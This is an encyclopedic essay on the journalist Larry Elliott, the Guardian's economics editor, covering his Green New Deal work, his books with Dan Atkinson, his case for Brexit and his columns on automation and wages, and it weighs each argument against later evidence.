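# Larry Elliott: economics editor of The Guardian, 1996 to 2024

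## Career from local newspapers to The Guardian, 1978 to 2024

Lawrence Brian "Larry" Elliott (born 29 August 1955) is an English journalist who was economics editor of The Guardian, a left-leaning British daily newspaper, from 1996 to November 2024. He is a critic of free markets who writes mostly about trade, finance, development and the British economy. Some of his columns deal with automation and work. He supported Brexit, unlike most of the paper's readers. He has published seven books, six of them with the journalist Dan Atkinson.

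Elliott studied history, not economics, at Fitzwilliam College, Cambridge. He worked at his first newspaper, the Evening Post-Echo in Hemel Hempstead, north-west of London, from 1978 to 1983. He then spent five years at the Press Association, the national news agency that sells its reports to newspapers, and joined The Guardian in 1988. He became its economics editor in 1996.

Elliott was economics editor for 28 years, from 1996 to 2024. The contributor's note beside his New Statesman magazine essay *Britain is trapped in the Long Seventies* gives those dates, and *Larry Elliott bids goodbye at the Guardian* (2024), a post on tutor2u, a British site for economics teachers, also gives 28 years. Some accounts credit him with 36 years in the post, but that figure covers his whole time at the paper, from 1988 to 2024.

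The economics editor of a national newspaper leads its reporting on the economy as a whole, rather than on particular companies. This covers the Budget, the Bank of England's interest-rate decisions, the monthly figures for prices and jobs, and the meetings of bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. The editor can also express opinions, and Elliott wrote opinion columns as well as news. In 1997 the UK Press Gazette, the trade paper for journalists, named him Business Journalist of the Year, according to Hachette Book Group's *Larry Eliott*, a publisher's biography that also describes him as a regular BBC broadcaster.

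Elliott also sat on the board of the Scott Trust, which owns The Guardian and exists to protect its independence. The trust became a limited company in October 2008 and all its trustees became directors, as the trade magazine InPublishing reported. Companies House's *Company Overview for THE SCOTT TRUST LIMITED (06706464)* dates his appointment to 7 October 2008, the same day as those of Alan Rusbridger, then the paper's editor, and Will Hutton, an earlier economics editor. Elliott was presumably already a trustee before the change. Biographies written after 2008 also list a seat on the council of the Overseas Development Institute, a London think tank on international development, and a visiting fellowship at the University of Hertfordshire, which SourceWatch's *Larry Elliott* mentions too.

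After leaving the job, Elliott was made a CBE (Commander of the Order of the British Empire) for services to economics journalism. The London Gazette's *Birthday Honours List* (2025), published on 14 June, lists him as "Lawrence Brian ELLIOTT, lately Economics Editor, The Guardian".

### The ideas he argued over

Elliott uses "neoliberalism" to mean the free-market policies dominant since about 1980: privatisation, deregulation, weaker unions and free movement of capital. Margaret Thatcher's governments brought them to Britain, and the Labour governments after 1997 left most of them in place. Few economists apply the word to themselves, and it groups policies that need not go together, since someone can want both private telephone companies and strong unions.

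The rival tradition is Keynesian, after the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1883–1946). Keynesians hold that governments should manage total spending in the economy to keep employment high. When firms and households all cut spending at once, they reduce each other's incomes, which can lead to further cuts and deepen a slump. Keynesians therefore want the state to borrow and spend until private demand recovers. Critics reply that governments get the timing wrong, that their borrowing can push up interest rates for everybody else, and that the extra money only raises prices once workers and factories are busy.

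Capital controls, which are legal limits on moving money across a country's borders, connect the two. Suppose the Bank of England wants an interest rate of 2 per cent to revive the economy while similar American assets pay 5 per cent. If money can move freely, investors sell pounds to buy dollars. The pound falls, imports cost more, and the Bank comes under pressure to raise its rate whether or not British employers can bear it. Controls prevent this by keeping the money in Britain. They also leave savers stuck with low returns and can deter foreign investors, who want to be able to take their money out. Britain had such controls for decades and scrapped them in 1979.

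### The Green New Deal Group

Elliott put his name to a full programme built on these ideas as a member of the Green New Deal Group, which began meeting in early 2007, before the banking crisis began. Its nine members included Hines, Caroline Lucas, then a Green member of the European Parliament, two former directors of Friends of the Earth, the tax campaigner Richard Murphy and the debt-relief campaigner Ann Pettifor. The New Economics Foundation, a London think tank, published the group's first report in July 2008. *A Green New Deal* described a "triple crunch" of financial crisis, climate change and dwindling oil, and traced all three to deregulated finance and the borrowing it encouraged. The members signed as individuals in alphabetical order, so Elliott's name coming first does not show how much of the text he wrote.

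The group argued that banks had been free to create credit almost without limit while charging high real rates of interest on it. They called this "easy but dear money" and wanted the reverse, money that was cheap but hard to get. In their example, a £1,000 investment repaid in equal instalments over 20 years costs £101.86 a year at 8 per cent interest and £61.16 at 2 per cent. That 40 per cent cut can decide whether anyone builds a wind farm or a well-insulated house, where nearly all the expense comes at the start and the savings arrive slowly. The group also wanted much tighter limits on lending, to stop cheap money from inflating another bubble, and capital controls, to stop it from flowing abroad.

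The group proposed to spend £50 billion or more a year, about 3 per cent of national income at the time, on energy efficiency and renewable power. Its slogan was "every building a power station", and a "carbon army" of hundreds of thousands of workers would do the installation. Rising carbon taxes and a windfall tax on oil and gas companies would pay for some of this, and public and private borrowing would pay for much of the rest.

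The group's case for the borrowing rests on the multiplier, which they credited to Keynes's follower Richard Kahn. The state pays a builder to insulate houses, the builder spends most of the wage on food and clothes, and the shopkeeper spends most of that. If people save a fifth of every extra pound, £1 of public investment produces £5 of income and £1 of new saving, which matches the sum borrowed. The group concluded that public investment creates the saving that finances it. The arithmetic is right for an economy with no taxes, no imports and plenty of idle workers, which Britain was about to have. Taxes change little, since the money flows back to the government. Imports matter more, because some of each round of spending then goes abroad, so the group wanted the money aimed at domestic firms.

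They expected their proposal for capital controls to attract the most scorn. In reply to economists who thought electronic money moved too quickly to police, they said that the authorities already tracked large transfers under anti-money-laundering rules. They added that British courts could refuse to enforce any contract that breached the controls, which would require neither police nor an international treaty. This is a decent answer on enforcement, but their evidence that controls do good is thinner. They pointed to Malaysia during the Asian crisis of the late 1990s and to the post-war boom, when most rich countries restricted capital, but the boom had other causes, including reconstruction and cheap oil. Even the Bank for International Settlements (the central banks' bank), which they quoted in support, had added that wider use of controls "would entail its own costs".

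Later events supported some of the report's claims but not others. The group warned about credit default swaps, a form of insurance against bad debts that lightly regulated firms had sold by the trillion. Two months after publication, the American insurer AIG needed a government rescue because of them. The group also repeated the International Energy Agency's expectation of an oil crunch in 2012, but world output kept rising, largely thanks to American shale. The group called capital controls "vital" for low interest rates, but the Bank of England cut its own rate to 0.5 per cent by March 2009 and kept it below 1 per cent for thirteen years without any such controls. The group had in mind the whole range of rates, including what banks charge ordinary borrowers, but the claim still looks too strong.

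The plan's main idea does not depend on the oil forecast. Pettifor (2019) restated the idea eleven years later in *The Green New Deal*, arguing that finance, the economy and the ecosystem are bound together, so nobody can repair the ecosystem without changing the other two.

Elliott signed the foreword to a follow-up pamphlet, Elliott, Simms and colleagues' *Triple crunch*, in October 2008, as governments were bailing out the banks. Much of the foreword repeats the July summary almost word for word. He added demands that ministers treat energy and climate as urgently as they had just treated the banks, and that any new Bretton Woods (the 1944 conference that designed the post-war monetary system) address all three problems together. He wrote that the new conference's purpose should not be to "put the financial liberalisation genie back into the bottle". This seems to conflict with a plan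 for capital controls, but he probably meant that a conference should not stop there. He was still a member of the group in December 2009, when it published Elliott, Hines and colleagues' *The Cuts Won't Work*, a report against austerity.

### The quarrel with academic economists

The 2008 report also makes the sweeping claim that "virtually none" of the economics then in practice was relevant or helpful to transforming the economy. This is strange because the report proposes carbon taxes a few pages away, and making the price of fuel include the damage it does has been textbook economics for about a century.

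Elliott later made the charge under his own name. In *Larry Elliott*, an interview with Fitzpatrick for the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity, he said that economics was "not a hard science" and was closer to "medieval witchcraft". They had been discussing the official forecasts for the aftermath of the Brexit vote, which had not come true. Then, in a column in late 2017, he criticised neoclassical economics, the mainstream approach that assumes individuals and firms make the best choices open to them and markets tend towards balance. He called it "an unquestioned belief system" whose followers treat doubters as "dangerous heretics". He also accused economists of using complex mathematics to mystify their subject, as the clergy of Luther's day had used Latin services to keep congregations from understanding.

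A group of economists replied within the week in Prospect magazine, and the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute best known for its work on tax and public spending, republished the piece. They compared a mathematical model to the London Tube map, which is deliberately unrealistic and would be useless otherwise. They argued that the selfish, rational individual in textbooks is a benchmark, and that economists spend most of their time studying departures from it. Using mathematics means having to state exactly which assumptions a conclusion needs, they said, and most economists do little of it anyway, since over three quarters of papers in a recent survey of top journals analysed data. They added that economics-bashing gives politicians an excuse to ignore evidence, which may be true but has no bearing on whether Elliott was right.

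The IFS reply largely succeeds in rebutting Elliott's claim that economists believe in self-correcting markets and rational consumers. It could cite the Nobel prizes awarded to Richard Thaler, who studies irrational behaviour, and Jean Tirole, who studies the power of large firms. These prizes suggest that the profession accepts such work.

The Tube map comparison addresses the objection that models are unrealistic, but not Elliott's charge about Latin, which was that outsiders cannot read them. Anyone can read a Tube map, whereas mathematics exposes hidden assumptions only to readers with the training, and a history graduate reporting on the Treasury's forecasts has to take a lot of it on trust. The comparison is also weak because a passenger who follows a bad map finds out at the next station. Many of the models that central banks used before 2008 wrongly left out the banking system as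 an unnecessary detail, and nobody suffered for it until the banks failed.

The figure of three quarters also does not settle whether economists shut out dissent, because it measures method. Researchers can test thousands of hypotheses within a framework without testing the framework itself, and dissenters would accuse the editors of the top journals of excluding them. Better evidence would be how often dissenting economists win posts and get published, but the IFS authors offered none. They did mention new teaching materials, such as the CORE course, that introduce students to data and market failures from the start. *Larry Elliott*, a profile by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, links him to its conference in Edinburgh in October 2017, where hundreds of people met to discuss the future of the profession. This counts somewhat against Elliott, since a creed with that many public doubters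 is not quite unquestioned, although the institute exists largely because its founders thought university departments were too closed.

Much of the quarrel arises because the two sides have different economists in mind. An economics editor deals daily with forecasts of growth, inflation and the effects of referendums. The IFS authors wrote that most economists do not try to predict crises, and nearly all their examples came from studies of particular policies: minimum wages, alcohol prices, nurse recruitment and the matching of kidneys to patients. They defend that work convincingly, but mostly do not defend the forecasters, who were Elliott's more natural target.

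### The last column

When he left in November 2024, Elliott wrote a column on seven lessons from his 28 years as economics editor. According to tutor2u's summary, he argued that the free-market experiment had failed and that no credible alternative had emerged. He also wrote about the shift in the world's economic centre of gravity and the reversal of globalisation.

The missing alternative is awkward for him, since he had signed one in 2008. Some of it became policy in a milder form. Large multinationals now report their profits and taxes to the authorities country by country, and the biggest British banks have to keep their high-street business legally separate from their trading. But no British government broke up the big banks or brought back capital controls, the proposals that would have done most to end the system he was writing against.

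## Books with Dan Atkinson and the case against the EU, 1998 to 2017

Elliott set out most of his case against free markets in books with Dan Atkinson (born 1961). The two overlapped at the Press Association in the 1980s and again at The Guardian, where Atkinson was a financial correspondent who specialised in regulation and fraud. In 2000 Atkinson became economics editor of The Mail on Sunday, a right-wing paper.

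Most of the books argue that Britain makes too little that other countries want to buy, and covers the gap by borrowing, selling assets and bidding up house prices. Some also contain forecasts specific enough to check.

### The Age of Insecurity

*The Age of Insecurity* came out in May 1998, a year after Tony Blair's Labour Party took office. Elliott and Atkinson argued that the free-market order built since the late 1970s had failed ordinary workers. The Publishers Weekly reviewer (1998) highlighted their evidence on downsizing, vanishing career ladders and the spread of low-paid, part-time work.

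Their more original claim was that Labour had shifted from regulating business to regulating people. A reviewer in The Independent's *Books* pages summarized the argument as saying that the citizen's money had been set free while his diet and sex life were opened to public inspection. They argued that people worried about their jobs and mortgages are easily won over by a government that offers protection from everything else. The reviewer liked the attack but doubted the psychology, since a worried person may just as well take more risks.

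Elliott and Atkinson called their remedy "green Keynesianism". It included capital controls, fairer distribution of income and price controls on essential goods. They also wanted higher petrol taxes, free rail vouchers and trains limited to 40 kilometres an hour, because fast trains supposedly keep people hooked on fast cars. The Independent's reviewer pointed out that these measures would indirectly bring back Blair's busybodies.

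John Redwood, a Conservative MP who had challenged John Major for the party leadership, enjoyed the book's attack on New Labour but rejected its main thesis. In *Fear in the global marketplace*, Redwood (1998) replied that dockers in the 1950s and steelworkers in the 1930s had also known insecure work, so globalisation could hardly have created it. He added that Elliott and Atkinson accepted the privatisations of the 1980s and offered no real alternative to the market. Reviewers, including sympathetic ones, made similar complaints about nearly every book that followed.

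The paperback had a new preface and afterword on the collapse of the rouble and the hedge-fund crisis of 1998, which Elliott and Atkinson took as support for their argument. In *It's the economy, stupid*, an admiring review in the small political magazine Lobster, Ramsay recalled that the book was widely ignored.

### Fantasy Island and the crash

*Fantasy Island* appeared in May 2007, shortly before Blair left office. Elliott and Atkinson credited his governments with, among other things, higher spending on education and welfare and an independent Bank of England. They then described seven illusions on which they thought the decade had rested, starting with debt. According to the summary in *We're All Living On Fantasy Island!*, on the personal finance website lovemoney, personal debt had risen from under £500 billion in 1997 to about £1.4 trillion, while the Treasury kept some of its liabilities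 off the books. Elliott and Atkinson expected lower investment, weaker consumer spending and a massive recession.

Elliott and Atkinson scorned the "knowledge economy" that was supposed to replace manufacturing. They wrote that Germany has factories while Britain has The Office, a television comedy. In The Engineer's *Isle of Blight?*, a trade magazine editor found this persuasive until he saw how they defined the term. Their definition covered advertising executives, lawyers, musicians and scriptwriters, but overlooked Rolls-Royce's research division and the technology firms growing out of universities.

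The recession began within a year of publication. Output fell by about 6 per cent between early 2008 and mid-2009, the worst slump since the 1930s. The prediction was a very good one, made when Gordon Brown, Blair's chancellor and successor, was saying he had abolished boom and bust.

The book was less good on how the crash would happen. None of the seven illusions in lovemoney's list concerns the banks' own finances, where the trouble started. Northern Rock failed in September 2007 because it had funded its mortgages with short-term loans from other financial firms, which stopped lending. The larger banks then lost heavily on commercial property and foreign assets. British households mostly kept up their mortgage payments, and repossessions peaked well below the level of the early 1990s. Indebted families deepened the slump by cutting their spending, but they did not bring down the banks.

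Elliott and Atkinson had also been warning about the system since 1998, and the economy grew in every year between the two books. A warning repeated for that long was likely to come true eventually, but they deserve credit for identifying excessive debt as the weakness when most commentators thought it was manageable.

*The Gods That Failed* followed in 2008, a few months before the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and dealt with finance much more directly. The "gods" were the people who ran banks, central banks and international institutions. Elliott and Atkinson (2008) called them the New Olympians because they were remote from everyday life and answerable to nobody, and dated their rise to the late 1960s.

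The book's account of the housing boom is the clearest economics in the series. Barnes quotes it at length in *The Gods That Failed, by Larry Elliott and Dan Atkinson*. Suppose a family owes £150,000 on a house worth £200,000. The house rises to £250,000, so the family borrows another £25,000 against it and spends the money on a car and a kitchen. That spending creates jobs and makes the economy look healthy. But the price rose only because other buyers had taken out bigger mortgages, so the family's borrowing depends on theirs. Growth continues as long as total borrowing keeps increasing. Once lenders hesitate, house prices and spending fall together.

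Banks had bundled mortgages into securities and sold them on, which Elliott and Atkinson said had spread the risk without removing it. Their proposals, which included tight control of finance, were close to those of the Labour left in the 1970s.

Reviewers disagreed about how much of this was argument. *The Gods that Failed by Larry Elliott & Dan Atkinson*, a post on Mark Pack's website, criticises Elliott and Atkinson for condemning deregulation in general without showing why any particular deregulation was wrong. It also points to two quotations from financiers a few pages apart, one suggesting that insiders knew to avoid the risky securities and the other that they did not know how many they owned. A Publishers Weekly notice, reproduced on Apple's sales page for the book, places the pair in a "parade of where-were-they-a-year-ago" experts. This was unfair, since they had published *Fantasy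 Island* a year earlier.

### Going South and the year 2014

Elliott and Atkinson published their next forecast, *Going South: Why Britain Will Have a Third World Economy by 2014*, in June 2012, when the economy appeared to be back in recession. It opens with a chapter called "Lagos-on-Thames", which contrasts Britain in June 1914 with an imagined Britain in June 2014.

In *Going South*, Elliott and Atkinson listed symptoms they associated with developing countries: a chronic balance of payments deficit, looming shortages of energy and food, a dysfunctional labour market, volatile growth and vulnerability to events abroad. They did not mean that British incomes would fall to Nigerian levels in two years. At a London School of Economics talk on the book that October, they called Britain a "sub-merging economy", according to Riley's notes, *Britain Going South* (2012). Elliott's evidence at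 the talk included the fact that the economy was still 4 per cent smaller than before the downturn and had gone thirty years without a surplus in goods.

In *Going South*, Tony Dolphin (2012), an economist at the centre-left think tank IPPR, objected that Elliott and Atkinson had set aside the accepted definitions of a developed economy and drawn up their own list of features of a "de-developing" one. Britain fitted the list, but so did many rich countries, including the United States, so the list was little help in judging whether Britain was joining the Third World. Dolphin called the relabelling an "unnecessary gimmick" because the evidence of relative decline was strong without it.

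In the ordinary sense of the words, the subtitle was badly wrong. British income per person in 2014 was above $40,000, more than three times the World Bank's threshold for a high-income country and more than ten times Nigeria's. Output grew by about 3 per cent that year, among the fastest rates in the G7.

The book's narrower predictions did better, though not well. Redford (2013), in *Britain's economic decline*, quotes a passage describing what Britain would be like by 2014, and most of it can be checked:

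| Prediction for 2014 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Trend growth of around 1 per cent a year | Growth of about 3 per cent in 2014, and just under 2 per cent a year over the decade |
| Higher inflation than other nations | 1.5 per cent, about the same as America and above the eurozone |
| A steadily worsening balance of payments | A current account deficit of about 5 per cent of national income, a record at the time |
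| American levels of income inequality | High for Europe, but below America |
| Unrest each summer | No repeat of the 2011 riots in 2012, 2013 or 2014 |

Elliott and Atkinson came closest to being right about the balance of payments. Britain imported about £120 billion more in goods than it exported, and its surplus in services covered most of the gap. But their diagnosis was slightly off, because the deficit widened mainly when earnings on British investments overseas fell, which had little to do with the decline of factories. Foreigners also kept financing the deficit without difficulty. According to Langhammer (2014), an enthusiastic reviewer for Labour Affairs magazine, the two had expected another financial crisis and saw no good reason why Britain could not end up like Argentina or Lebanon. They thought Britain might be within five years of failing to keep the lights on. They compared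 the Bank of England's money creation to that of Germany in 1923 and Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe, and they recommended generators, arable farms and fax machines as investments.

By the time Langhammer's review came out, City and institutional forecasters, whose forecasts Elliott liked to mock, were predicting growth of between 1.8 and 3 per cent for 2014. They were much more accurate than Elliott and Atkinson, though the comparison is not quite fair because they had eighteen months' more information.

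Elliott could reasonably answer that a single good year proves little. Real wages in 2014 were well below their 2008 level, and output per hour worked had barely changed since the crisis. Both have stayed weak since. A subtitle about slow relative decline would have held up. A writer for SPERI, the University of Sheffield's political economy institute, disliked the "Third World" label but thought Elliott and Atkinson had achieved an "intellectual breakthrough" by treating Britain as a country that needed a development model, as poorer countries do.

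They considered two such models but settled on neither: Sweden, with high taxes and generous public services, and "Freeport", a low-tax, lightly regulated Britain like Singapore. Matthews, in *The future's not ours to see*, complained that they dismissed Sweden within a couple of pages based on a remark by the BBC journalist Evan Davis, who suspected that most people would not pay a high price for universal services. Dolphin still had no clear idea what a British model would look like, beyond better education and an active industrial strategy.

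### The euro

*Europe Isn't Working* appeared in May 2016, a month before the referendum on EU membership. It argued against the European single currency and was written for people on the left who felt uneasy about opposing the euro because of who else opposed it.

The core argument concerns what happens when a country's costs rise too far above its neighbours'. If Greek wages and prices are 20 per cent too high for Greek firms to compete with German ones, and Greece has its own currency, the drachma can fall by about a fifth and make Greek exports cheaper overnight. Inside the euro this cannot happen, so employers have to cut wages one workplace at a time, usually only after unemployment has made workers desperate. Debts meanwhile stay the same size in euros while the incomes that must repay them shrink. Lobster's *Europe Isn't Working* quotes Elliott and Atkinson as writing that if the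 value of money cannot move, then jobs, living standards and exports "must move more violently".

They compared this to the gold standard, the older system of fixed currencies, which also put all the pressure to adjust on countries in deficit rather than those in surplus. They thought the euro's designers had misread America as well. The dollar works across fifty states because the country has a large federal budget, a flexible labour market and a common language, and because the political union came first.

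Robert Zymek, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, agreed that these flaws were real. But in *Review of "Europe Isn't Working" (L. Elliott and D. Atkinson)*, Zymek (2017) noted that economists had worked out the theory behind them in the 1960s, and that Elliott and Atkinson credited them only as an afterthought. He added that fixed exchange rates explain just part of the crisis that began in 2010. Large debts had also built up between member countries during the boom, banks were fragile, and no national central bank could act as lender of last resort. Europe can repair those weaknesses without abolishing the euro, and by then it had started to. Zymek also observed that Elliott and Atkinson admitted a breakup would be painful and expensive but never said what should replace the euro.

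The publisher promised an account of why "the Union will unravel". Ten years later, no country has left the euro, and Croatia and Bulgaria have joined it. Elliott and Atkinson were right about the misery the currency would cause in southern Europe, and *The Age of Insecurity* had anticipated trouble as early as 1998. But they underestimated how far governments would go to keep the euro.

*Europe Didn't Work: Why We Left and How to Get the Best from Brexit* (2017) is almost certainly the 2016 book with a chapter added, under a new title and subtitle. The page numbers that reviewers cite from the 2016 edition fit the 2017 chapter divisions listed on the publisher's page (Elliott and Atkinson, 2017). The old text ended at about page 284, and the new edition adds a 29-page chapter starting on page 285. The usual count of six books with Atkinson therefore includes this one twice.

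### The left-wing case for leaving

Britain never joined the euro, so the currency's failings are not in themselves a reason to leave the EU. Zymek suspected that the word "Europe" was in the title to help sales. By contrast, the socialist reviewer Allday was exasperated that the authors kept blaming the currency when he thought their evidence showed the whole EU was at fault.

Elliott went further in his own name. In a May 2016 column he argued for leaving and called the EU "the USSR without the gulag", according to Henkel's *Support for Brexit is no longer a minority viewpoint*. He gave his reasons most fully in *'The establishment is trying to keep us in the EU'* (2018), an interview with the pro-Brexit online magazine spiked. He said he had voted to leave in the 1975 referendum, when he was 19, for "Bennite reasons". Tony Benn, then a Labour cabinet minister, had argued that membership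 took power from voters and favoured employers over workers. Elliott had hardly changed his mind in 40 years. He still thought the EU was undemocratic and run for big business, and pointed to the treatment of Greece and the number of corporate lobbyists in Brussels.

His other reason was tactical. He believed that economies change through shocks, and that Brexit was a massive one. He thought it would make the status quo impossible to defend and free governments to run their own trade policy, support chosen industries and renationalise others. He wanted them to use that freedom to shift the economy away from London and the south-east, towards the places that had voted Leave.

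The argument is weak because little of this required leaving the EU. EU law does not forbid public ownership, and France and Germany both have state railways. Britain ran the East Coast main line as a public company from 2009 to 2015 and took over several banks. EU rules limited subsidies to firms, but Britain used far less of what they allowed than Germany did. British governments had avoided industrial policy mainly because they did not believe in it, and leaving the EU did not change their minds. Trade policy is the exception, since members cannot make their own trade deals.

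In his Varsity interview of early 2017, Elliott told Fitzpatrick it was unsurprising that half the country voted for Brexit after 30 or 40 years of wealth collecting at the very top. He said nearly all the gains had gone to one corner of Britain, while the north of England, Wales and Scotland lost their industry. People had also stopped trusting experts, because politicians broke their promises and economists' forecasts did not come true. He objected to anyone calling Leave voters stupid and wanted opportunity, income and jobs redistributed to them.

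This explains a good deal about Stoke-on-Trent and Hartlepool, but not about Scotland, which lost as much heavy industry as anywhere and voted 62 per cent to Remain. Liverpool and Manchester also voted Remain, by similar or slightly smaller margins. Age and education divided the two sides more sharply than income did, and many comfortable pensioners in southern England voted Leave. Economic neglect was probably a cause of the result, but not the main one everywhere.

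### Forecasts and costs

Elliott's favourite evidence against the forecasters is that the slump they predicted never came. In May 2016 the Treasury said a vote to leave would cause an immediate recession and add about half a million to unemployment. The economy kept growing and unemployment fell. Eaton (2026), who thinks Brexit has been very costly, accepts in *We can't afford the Brexit Tax* that this failed warning is one reason people play down the cost.

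But the Treasury had also published a long-run forecast, which Elliott's criticism fits much less well. The Treasury estimated that leaving with a trade deal like Canada's would make the economy about 6 per cent smaller after fifteen years than if Britain had stayed in the EU. Economists cannot observe how Britain would have grown if it had stayed, so they compare it with a weighted mix of countries whose combined growth closely tracked Britain's before 2016. They then measure how far Britain has since fallen behind that mix.

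In November 2025 the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues combined this method with data from a long-running survey of British firms. They estimated that Brexit had cut national income by 6 to 8 per cent by 2025, investment by 12 to 18 per cent and productivity by 3 to 4 per cent. They also found that economists' forecasts from around the time of the referendum were accurate over five years but too optimistic over ten. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, has long assumed that Brexit will eventually reduce productivity by about 4 per cent.

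Simon Wren-Lewis, an Oxford macroeconomist, writes in *What is wrong with Boring Budgets?* (2026) that Brexit has without doubt "significantly reduced UK growth and productivity" over the decade, for reasons economists had explained beforehand. He thinks most of the damage is reversible and welcomes the first steps Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has taken towards reversing it.

Elliott has offered several replies over the years. In 2018 he told spiked that growth had slowed mainly because businesses were putting off investment, and he blamed the "wall-to-wall diet of negativity" in the media. Bloom and colleagues also give uncertainty as a main cause, but firms were uncertain because nobody knew what the trading rules would be, which they could see without the media's help. Elliott also said that the official studies assumed no other changes in how the economy was run. This is a fair point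 about what such forecasts mean, since a government could in principle have made up the loss with better policies. But it would have needed improvements worth 6 per cent of national income that it could not have made as an EU member, and no government since 2016 has come close.

Elliott later replied that Europe was doing worse. In a December 2023 column he wrote that Brexit was not a disaster and that Britain had escaped the "nasty nationalism seen across the Channel". *Land of hope and tolerance* (2023), a letter that The Guardian declined to print, cited evidence in response of a surge in racist hate crime since the referendum. The following summer anti-immigrant riots broke out in several English towns, and the populist party Reform UK led the national polls for most of 2025. According to *The Guardian's chief Brexiteer is stepping down. Good*, a hostile account in the anti-Brexit weekly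 The New World, Elliott said in his farewell column of November 2024 that critics of Brexit were "jumping the gun" and that the real failure lay in the EU.

Jeremy Hunt, a former Conservative chancellor, has made a similar point about weak growth in France and Germany. The point has some merit, because comparing Britain with a group of countries weighted heavily towards America will reflect America's unusually strong growth since the pandemic and exaggerate the cost of Brexit. But Germany's troubles with expensive gas and falling sales to China are little guide to how new trade barriers affected Britain. Evidence from individual firms, which does not depend on the choice of comparison countries, also indicates a substantial loss.

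The democratic half of Elliott's case is much harder to refute with numbers. Springford (2026), in *An honest argument against Rejoin*, advises opponents of rejoining to stop disputing the economics and argue openly that it is worth being somewhat poorer for the sake of national autonomy. Elliott could have said that sincerely in 1975, but he instead told spiked that the idea of Brexit impoverishing Britain was "complete cobblers".

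## Automation and AI in his writing

Elliott wrote about technology long before he wrote about robots. In *The Age of Insecurity*, according to the publisher's description, Elliott and Atkinson urged the government to turn its fast-improving surveillance technology away from citizens and on to the financial system. This followed from their complaint that New Labour had loosened controls on finance while policing people. The Green New Deal report used a similar idea ten years later in its plan for enforcing capital controls. After 2008 regulators began to watch finance more closely, for instance by making firms report their derivatives trades to central databases, but governments did not watch citizens any less.

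By 2017 Elliott was writing about how machines would affect wages. This section relies on other writers' quotations and summaries of his columns on automation, so it may omit some of his caveats.

### Robots and the middle class

His main column on the subject argued that robots would hollow out the middle class rather than reduce the number of jobs. Hollowing out means losing middle-income jobs while low-paid and high-paid jobs remain or grow. The University of Kent's *Automation will not lead to fewer jobs…*, a notice about the column featuring research by the Kent economist Christian Siegel, dates it to Sunday 20 August but gives no year. That date fell on a Sunday in both 2017 and 2023, but the column must be from 2017 because Elliott expected interest rates to stay low, and by August 2023 the Bank of England had raised its rate to 5.25 per cent.

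National Review, a conservative American magazine, quoted at length a column in which Elliott started from Moravec's paradox, that logic is easy for machines and hard for people, while perception and movement are hard for machines and easy for people. Hans Moravec and other AI researchers noticed in the 1980s that a computer could play draughts as well as an adult but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Elliott gave his own example, that anyone who wanted to beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world chess champion, would choose a computer, but would choose a human to clean the pieces afterwards.

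Elliott took the next step in his argument from Dhaval Joshi, an economist at the investment research firm BCA Research. Joshi argued that people evolved skills such as logic and algebra recently, and that jobs that rely on them tend to pay middling wages. Movement and perception evolved much earlier, and jobs that rely on them tend to pay badly. Machines therefore take middle-income jobs, while the economy creates many low-paid ones.

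This can happen even while employment rises. Suppose software replaces ten analysts who earn £40,000 each, and twelve people find work in cafés and bars at £20,000 each. Employment has risen by a fifth, but the total wage bill has fallen from £400,000 to £240,000. The £160,000 difference goes to the firm's owners, to the software company or to customers through lower prices.

Elliott thought this was already happening, and that it explained why wage growth had hardly picked up in Britain and the United States in 2017 despite low unemployment. Pay normally rises faster when unemployment is low because employers have to compete for workers, a relationship economists call the Phillips curve. Elliott suggested that former analysts and machine operators were now walking dogs and waiting at tables. His evidence, also from Joshi, was that bars and restaurants had for many years been the fastest-growing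 part of American employment. He expected wage growth and interest rates to stay low and people to borrow to keep spending. He thought inequality and political discontent would grow without sustained redistribution.

This is thin evidence. Between 2010 and 2017 American employers added more jobs in professional and business services, many of them well paid, than in restaurants. Pay was also growing slowly in jobs that had not been automated, so a change in the mix of jobs cannot explain most of the weakness in pay. America's Employment Cost Index, which tracks pay for a fixed mix of jobs, was growing by about 2.5 per cent a year in 2017, compared with more than 3 per cent before the financial crisis.

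Joshi's argument also does not make clear why middle-income jobs should suffer most. If machines are good at logic, they should threaten actuaries and software engineers at least as much as clerks. The labour economist Autor (2015) had a better explanation in *Why are there still so many jobs*. Computers replaced people in routine tasks that a programmer could write down as rules, such as bookkeeping, and made people who were good at solving problems more valuable. That explains why middle-income jobs were lost but those at the top were not. Autor did not expect this loss to continue very far.

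National Review, a conservative magazine, agreed with much of the column. Its main historical objection was that Elliott had been too quick to say that the Luddites, the textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, were wrong. In the first half of the nineteenth century, output per worker in Britain grew while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Economic historians call this the "Engels pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the conditions of English workers at the time. Wages began to keep up with productivity only after about 1850, when a weaver who had lost his trade at 30 in 1815 would have been 65. The magazine concluded that the Luddites had been broadly right about themselves and their children, but very wrong about their grandchildren. This strengthens Elliott's case, since it shows that a new technology can hold wages down for decades even if it eventually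 makes everybody richer.

### Where the extra jobs would come from

The magazine was not convinced that robots would create more jobs. In its summary of Elliott's reasoning, which it admitted was simplified, mass unemployment would destroy demand for what the robots produced, and this would limit how much work employers automated.

If automation did threaten demand, firms would probably continue with it anyway, because no single employer has a reason to limit it. A supermarket that replaces a thousand cashiers saves all of their wages and loses only the small part they used to spend in its shops. Every other employer can make the same calculation.

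The threat to demand may also be smaller than Elliott assumed. John Lewis, a Bank of England economist, pointed out on the Bank's staff blog in 2016 that somebody must own the robots and receive the income from them. The owners can spend, invest or save that income, and a central bank can cut interest rates if they save too much. Investors had the same argument in February 2026, after a widely read essay by the research firm Citrini predicted that AI would cause a collapse in spending. Fortune (2026) reported that the financial firm Citadel replied that this would require labour income to vanish and the owners of capital to spend nothing. Citadel was right about the extreme case, but a shift of income from wages to profits can still weaken demand, because rich people save more of each extra pound than low-paid workers do. Elliott's worry about debt roughly fits this milder case.

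Lewis offered a better reason to expect more jobs. In his parable, firms give fishermen better nets. Each fisherman catches more, so it is profitable to keep them all on, and competition between firms raises their wages. This works as long as someone has to handle the net. If the net could cast and haul itself, an extra fisherman would add nothing to the catch. Lewis accepted that robots might one day replace workers in this way, but he did not think it would happen soon.

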